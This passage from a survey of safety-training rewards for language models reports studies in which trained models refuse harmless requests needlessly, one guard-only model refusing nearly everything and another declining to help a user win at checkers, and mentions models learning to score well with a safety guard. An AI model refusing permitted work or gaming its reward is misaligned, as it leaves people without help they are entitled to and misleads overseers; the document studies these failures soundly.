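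SEAR was also better at recovering when the researchers replaced the beginning of its reasoning with harmful text. Its answers to one set of harmful prompts then had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only on its answers. The method would still be risky in a product that showed users the reasoning, because the reasoning may contain the instructions that the final answer withholds.

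### Credit for refusing for the right reason

A reward can also check why the model refused. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained models to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as harmless, an attempt to get harmful content, or an attempt to extract confidential instructions. It also states whether the model will answer, refuse or redirect the user.

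The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

If the model mistakes a harmless request for an attack and refuses, it doesn't receive the 2-point reward for a safe answer. Getting both the plan and the answer right earns 2.5 points more than giving a safe response with the wrong plan.

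If the model mistakes an attack for a harmless request, the table gives an unsafe answer 0 and a refusal −0.5. Jampani and colleagues describe safe answers with a wrong plan as preferable to unsafe ones, but in this case the table's values alone favour the unsafe answer. The full reward also includes separate scores for safety, helpfulness and other qualities, and these have to outweigh the 0.5 difference for the refusal to score higher.

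They compared this reward with several alternatives on a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Imitating example plans and answers | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Then rewarding the answer alone | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Then rewarding the answer after a free-form explanation | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Then adding separate rewards for plan and answer | 24.0% | 11.0% |
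| Then making the main answer reward depend on the plan | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same model, data and component scores. Requiring a correct plan reduced both successful attacks and needless refusals. The result for this reward is an average of three runs. The team also tried six sets of values for the main reward. Compared with separate rewards, all six led to fewer needless refusals and five led to fewer successful attacks, so the benefit doesn't depend on the exact values 2.0 and −0.5.

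The harmless test prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and weren't designed to look dangerous, so a 2 percent refusal rate on them doesn't predict the rate on XSTest. The team also ran a smaller test of 180 prompts that included harmless questions about security, and reports that the methods ranked in the same order.

Like other rewards that depend on the type of prompt, this one needs a correct label for every training request. Developers can inspect the category label the model produces, but it doesn't prove that the model understood the request, since the model might label a request as an attack because of one suspicious word.

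### Image generators

There is little evidence about borderline penalties in image generators. *OVERT* (2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts that are likely to trigger needless refusals, along with 1,785 unsafe prompts, across nine categories. Developers can use it to measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with unsafe ones, but it doesn't show how changing a penalty during training would affect either rate.

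The models trained by Yao and colleagues read pictures but respond in text, so their results don't answer this question directly. To avoid a penalty, an image generator asked for a battle scene could refuse, draw the battle without visible wounds, or produce a picture too unclear for the classifier to flag. Counting refusals would identify the first outcome, but it wouldn't show whether the other users received a useful partial answer or a bad picture.

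## How much task performance does each design cost?

Safety training can make a model refuse needlessly or answer less usefully when requests touch on safety, and it can also cause more mistakes on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming. A reward can reduce one problem while worsening the other, so a single "utility" score can hide what users lose.

### Why a safety reward could affect mathematics

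Researchers call the loss on ordinary tasks a *safety tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper on the "alignment tax", and the newer term to a 2025 study of *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

max(J₀ − J₁, 0)

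where J₀ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards.

In principle, this tax can be zero, as the formula for the best policy under a KL term shows. Let g be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then changes the share of correct answers to a prompt by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average both run over the starting model's outputs. On an algebra problem every output is equally safe, so r is constant, the covariance is zero and accuracy stays the same. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use the same argument in reverse to explain why rewarding correct mathematics need not make a model less safe. In their tests, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 3 percentage points. *Supervised fine-tuning*,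 which trains a model to imitate example responses, raised it by about 25.

The formula leaves out the spillover between prompts that comes from shared weights. The size of this spillover depends on the reward, but also on the training data, the algorithm and how far training moves the model.

### Qwen's guard-only and hybrid rewards

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures both costs for the two rewards. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or reason first. The guard-only reward gave 1 to a safe response and 0 to any other, and the guard checked the reasoning as well as the final answer. The hybrid reward capped the score at −10 for an unsafe response and −5 for a refusal, and gave any other response its helpfulness score.

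Before training, the team sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. They tested the trained models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary requests. To avoid giving credit to models that had only learned to score well with the guard, they judged safety with two other models, a large Qwen model and WildGuard.

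The last four columns cover ordinary tasks. Arena-Hard gives a win rate on general requests, AIME25 tests competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA tests advanced science. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, untrained | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
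| Direct, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, untrained | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model learned to refuse, as the team had warned it might. It's unclear whether the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts or only the harmless ones, but the result is bad either way. If it covers all of them, then even if the model refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 64 percent of the harmless ones in direct mode and about half in reasoning mode.

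The rate probably covers all the prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* reports that the untrained Qwen3-4B refused none of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. If the rate does cover all the prompts, the hybrid model hardly ever refused harmful prompts either, and most of its safe responses must have been partial answers or safe alternatives, which a −5 for refusing encourages.

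Those responses are harder to judge than refusals. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on the guard-only model, but in direct mode the Qwen judge classified 13.5 percent of the hybrid model's responses as unsafe, while WildGuard classified only 1.9 percent as unsafe. The safety loss from the hybrid reward therefore depends heavily on which judge is right.

On ordinary tasks, the ranking changes. The guard-only model, which refused nearly everything in the safety test, lost only 1 or 2 points on Arena-Hard and did slightly better at competition mathematics. Its refusals evidently stayed close to the kind of prompt it had trained on. The hybrid model gained on Arena-Hard, but it scored below the guard-only model on AIME25 and GPQA in both modes. In reasoning mode, its average over mathematics, programming and science fell by 2.6 points from the untrained model's, compared with 1.3 for the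 guard-only model. Most of that came from a drop of 4.7 points on GPQA. The Qwen Team say that the hybrid model "retains high general capability", which is fair as a summary, although a user with science questions might notice the difference. (They give no margins of error, so some of these changes may be chance.)

The experiment can't show what a weak penalty does, because it is unclear how the hybrid reward scores "controversial" outputs. The guard-only reward gives them 0. The hybrid reward's formula depends on whether a response "is unsafe", but the text beside it defines when a response "is safe". If every response that isn't safe counts as unsafe, a controversial response scores at most −10, like a clearly unsafe one. If "is unsafe" refers only to the guard's unsafe label, a controversial response keeps its whole helpfulness score and isn't penalised at all.

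The hybrid also differs from the guard-only reward in several ways at once: it adds a helpfulness score, penalises refusals and spreads the rewards over a much wider range. The refusal penalty is the obvious explanation for the low refusal rate, but a helpfulness model would probably have given refusals lower scores anyway. Measuring how much the −5 penalty contributed would require training a model with the helpfulness score alone.

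### Safe-completions against refusal training

OpenAI's safe-completions experiments cover safety-related requests, so they measure only the first cost. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. One learned to either comply or refuse, while the other learned safe completions and was rewarded with the product of its helpfulness and safety scores. Both models had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those two models differ in many other ways.

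Human reviewers read pairs of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people on each pair. They applied their own idea of safety and never saw OpenAI's rules. The helpfulness figures are the share of pairs in which a model's answer won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
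| Controlled pair | More helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | More helpful | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Helpfulness improves substantially, with no apparent loss of safety. Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating a third less often in the controlled pair, and half as often for GPT-5 as for o3.

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. On openly malicious prompts, the helpfulness of the controlled safe-completions model rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point while still refusing if it adds a useful paragraph. The graders also scored helpfulness only for safe responses, so each model's average covers a different set of answers.

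The severity results are the most relevant to asymmetric penalties. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 620 prompts about biological risk and graded how much harm each unsafe response could do. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses, 14.7 percent could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses, so the drop was proportionally larger when measured across all responses. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about equal and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

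The controlled safe-completions model did slightly worse than the matching refusal-trained model in one category, malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. The product reward makes that plausible, since a helpful answer with a minor violation can score higher than a bare refusal.

None of this shows that grading the penalty by severity caused the improvement. The safe-completions model also learned from different examples, which taught it to choose between answering fully, answering within limits and refusing with a suggestion. Its helpfulness score included credit for offering alternatives. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit requests to allow general information where the old policy called for a refusal. Isolating the effect of grading would require repeating the training with mild violations scored 0, like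 grave ones, and everything else unchanged.

### Consulting the rules only when needed

Safety training often teaches a model to recite rules in its reasoning, and a model that has memorised many rules may apply one to almost any request. One model in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* declined to help a user beat his wife at checkers because this might belittle her. The paper's method, ASCL, keeps the rules in a separate document of 107 items, which the model can choose to consult when a request seems to call for them.

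The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 3,500 examples and then used reinforcement learning. On a sensitive but harmless prompt, a safe response earned 0.5 and compliance earned another 1, so a safe answer was worth 1.5 and a refusal 0.5. (Taken literally, an unsafe answer would still earn 1 for compliance, twice as much as a refusal. This matters only if someone has wrongly sorted a dangerous prompt into the harmless group.) These are the averages over five safety tests and five tests of needless refusal:

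| Model | Safe, untrained | Safe, after imitation | Safe, after RL | Needless refusals, untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.7% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 6.0% | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| 8 billion | 68.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| 14 billion | 73.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 5.9% | 17.0% | 5.8% |

Imitation made the models safe but nearly tripled needless refusals, and the reward for compliance brought refusals back down. Much of the average improvement came from one test, the hard part of OR-Bench, where the 4B model's refusals fell from 19.8 percent to 6.0 percent. The sensitive training prompts came from the same benchmark's larger collection. On the other four tests, the 4B model's average refusal rate rose from 2.6 to 6.0 percent. The guard model that supplied the safety reward was from the same family as the test judge, a risk that the Qwen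 Team had deliberately avoided.

General reasoning declined a little. Compared with an untrained model using the same lookup tool, the three trained models, in order of size, lost an average of 1.1, 2.5 and 1.9 points across five tests. The largest model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 96.8 to 92.5 percent. The researchers say that learning to reason about safety did not carry over to general reasoning.

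During reinforcement learning, the models increasingly looked up the rules whether or not they needed them. To discourage this, the researchers ran a side experiment that deducted 0.1 for each lookup on sensitive prompts, where a good answer earned 1.5. In fewer than 50 training steps, the 4B model stopped looking up the rules for those prompts. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the 0.1 when nothing else separates the responses in a group. There was also no KL term to slow the change. A weak penalty on borderline outputs could likewise eliminate them wherever the other rewards are tied.

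The alternative they settled on leaves the reward alone and gives more weight to whichever action is rarer in the group. If six of eight responses consult the rules and two don't, the signal for each of the two counts about 1.7 times as much as it otherwise would relative to the six. On the 4B model:

| Training | Safe | Needless refusals | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.1% | 4.4% | 76.5% |
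| GRPO with the 0.1 penalty | 98.7% | 5.5% | 74.5% |
| Extra weight for the rarer action | 98.9% | 6.0% | 79.1% |

The reweighting kept more of the model's reasoning ability than ordinary GRPO did, at the price of slightly more refusals.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the loss?

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, argue that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models safer without the damage that supervised fine-tuning does. They trained two models to imitate responses from three safety datasets, called R2D-R1, SafeChain and STAR-1. They also trained both models by reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts. In the table, safety is the score on AIR-Bench, which counts refusals of risky requests, and reasoning is the average of four mathematics and science tests:

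| Training | DeepSeek 7B: safety | DeepSeek 7B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| Imitating R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| Imitating SafeChain | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| Imitating STAR-1 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning preserved task performance best, but the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. Imitating STAR-1 didn't lower either model's average score, while imitating R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's by almost 8 points.

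Jia and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model explore fewer lines of reasoning. They measured how uncertain the model was about what to write next at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it may change course. On AIME24 problems, this uncertainty fell from 3.12 bits to 2.73 after the model imitated STAR-1, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. The model still scored slightly higher on AIME24 after imitating STAR-1 (46.9 percent) than before (46.3 percent), so the lower uncertainty did not visibly hurt its performance there.

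Their reward may explain more of their results than their algorithm does. It came from a general preference model that scores overall quality with no explicit safety penalty, so it could reward good reasoning as well as safe behaviour. They also didn't measure needless refusals, and a benchmark that counts refusals as safe can't reveal them.

Two other studies trained the same DeepSeek model, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the much larger R1. Both used GRPO as a baseline. Sun and colleagues rewarded it only for safe responses. Each study averaged its own set of reasoning tests, so the rows are comparable only within themselves:

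| Study | Untrained | Imitating STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* | 69.2 | 68.2 | 67.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 |

With one model and one dataset, imitation lowered task performance by 0, 1 or 4 points, depending on the study. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation in one study, worse in another and about the same in the third. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations can mislead, argues that such trade-offs depend on the training and testing procedure and that nobody should assume a loss is unavoidable. These three rows support that view. Some of the disagreement is noise, because Sun and colleagues' AIME24 scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 30 problems, in which case a single problem would move their average by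 0.67 points.

Larger models may lose less task performance from reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model's performance fell by 0.9 points after GRPO and by 4.7 points after imitating STAR-1.

The amount of change in safety behaviour may matter too. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives results for four models before and after ordinary GRPO. Here the harmful share is the average over three safety tests, and the refusals are of safe XSTest prompts:

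| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% → 33.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 74.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 20.0% | 0.4% → 2.0% | 76.1 → 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57.9% → 30.8% | 1.2% → 6.4% | 69.2 → 67.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 52.0% → 13.0% | 0.4% → 25.6% | 67.7 → 63.3 |

GRPO barely changed the safety of the Qwen models, and they kept their reasoning scores. The DeepSeek 8B model became much safer, but it lost more than 4 points on reasoning and began refusing a quarter of the safe prompts. With only four models from two families, these losses could reflect something about the DeepSeek models rather than the safety gain. Still, a report that a training method preserved a model's abilities means little without a figure for how much safer the model became.

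### Protecting other skills during safety training

Some methods try to limit the spillover directly. *SAVeR²* mixes mathematics, programming and general reasoning tasks into safety training and compares the directions in which the two goals would move the weights. Call the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r. If their dot product is negative, the safety update would undo some of the reasoning update, so Sun and colleagues replace it with

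g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

The correction removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning. For example, if the reasoning update is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety update is g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected safety update is (0, 0.8). Sun and colleagues prove that the correction prevents any loss of reasoning reward to a first approximation, with an error that shrinks as the training steps get smaller. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning tasks in the training mix.

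They describe the result as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The 7B model's average over five general tests fell by only 0.7 points, and its MATH-500 score rose slightly. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent, even though the training mix included programming. That score was 32.5 percent without the correction and 30.1 percent without any reasoning data, so mixing in ordinary tasks appears to have protected programming more than the correction did.

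*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* proposes Beacon, a method that applies the KL term only to harmless prompts. This lets the model move as far as it needs to from its unsafe answers while staying close to its old behaviour on harmless prompts. Beacon also trains on example safe responses to harmful prompts. On the DeepSeek 8B model, which ordinary GRPO had damaged so much, the paper reports that Beacon has a harmful share of 8.2 percent, needless refusals of 0.4 percent and a reasoning average of 67.9, slightly above the untrained model's.

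ThinkSafe, the method in which a model learns from its own safe responses, kept that model's reasoning score at 67.6 in the same tests but left the share of harmful responses at 24.9 percent, nearly twice that of ordinary GRPO. Lee and colleagues present it as a middle ground that needs less compute, and that description seems reasonable.

Preserving a model's mathematical ability does not by itself prevent it from refusing harmless prompts. After *SAVeR²* training, the 7B model refused 47.7 percent of harmless prompts across three tests, compared with 4.7 percent before training. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts that look dangerous, with rewards for recognising them as harmless, answering consistently with that judgment and being useful. Refusals fell to 22.3 percent, almost five times the original rate, and the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. The model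 that kept its reasoning ability was apparently the one that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, because the safety scores published with its mathematics and programming results match those of the version without these extra rewards.
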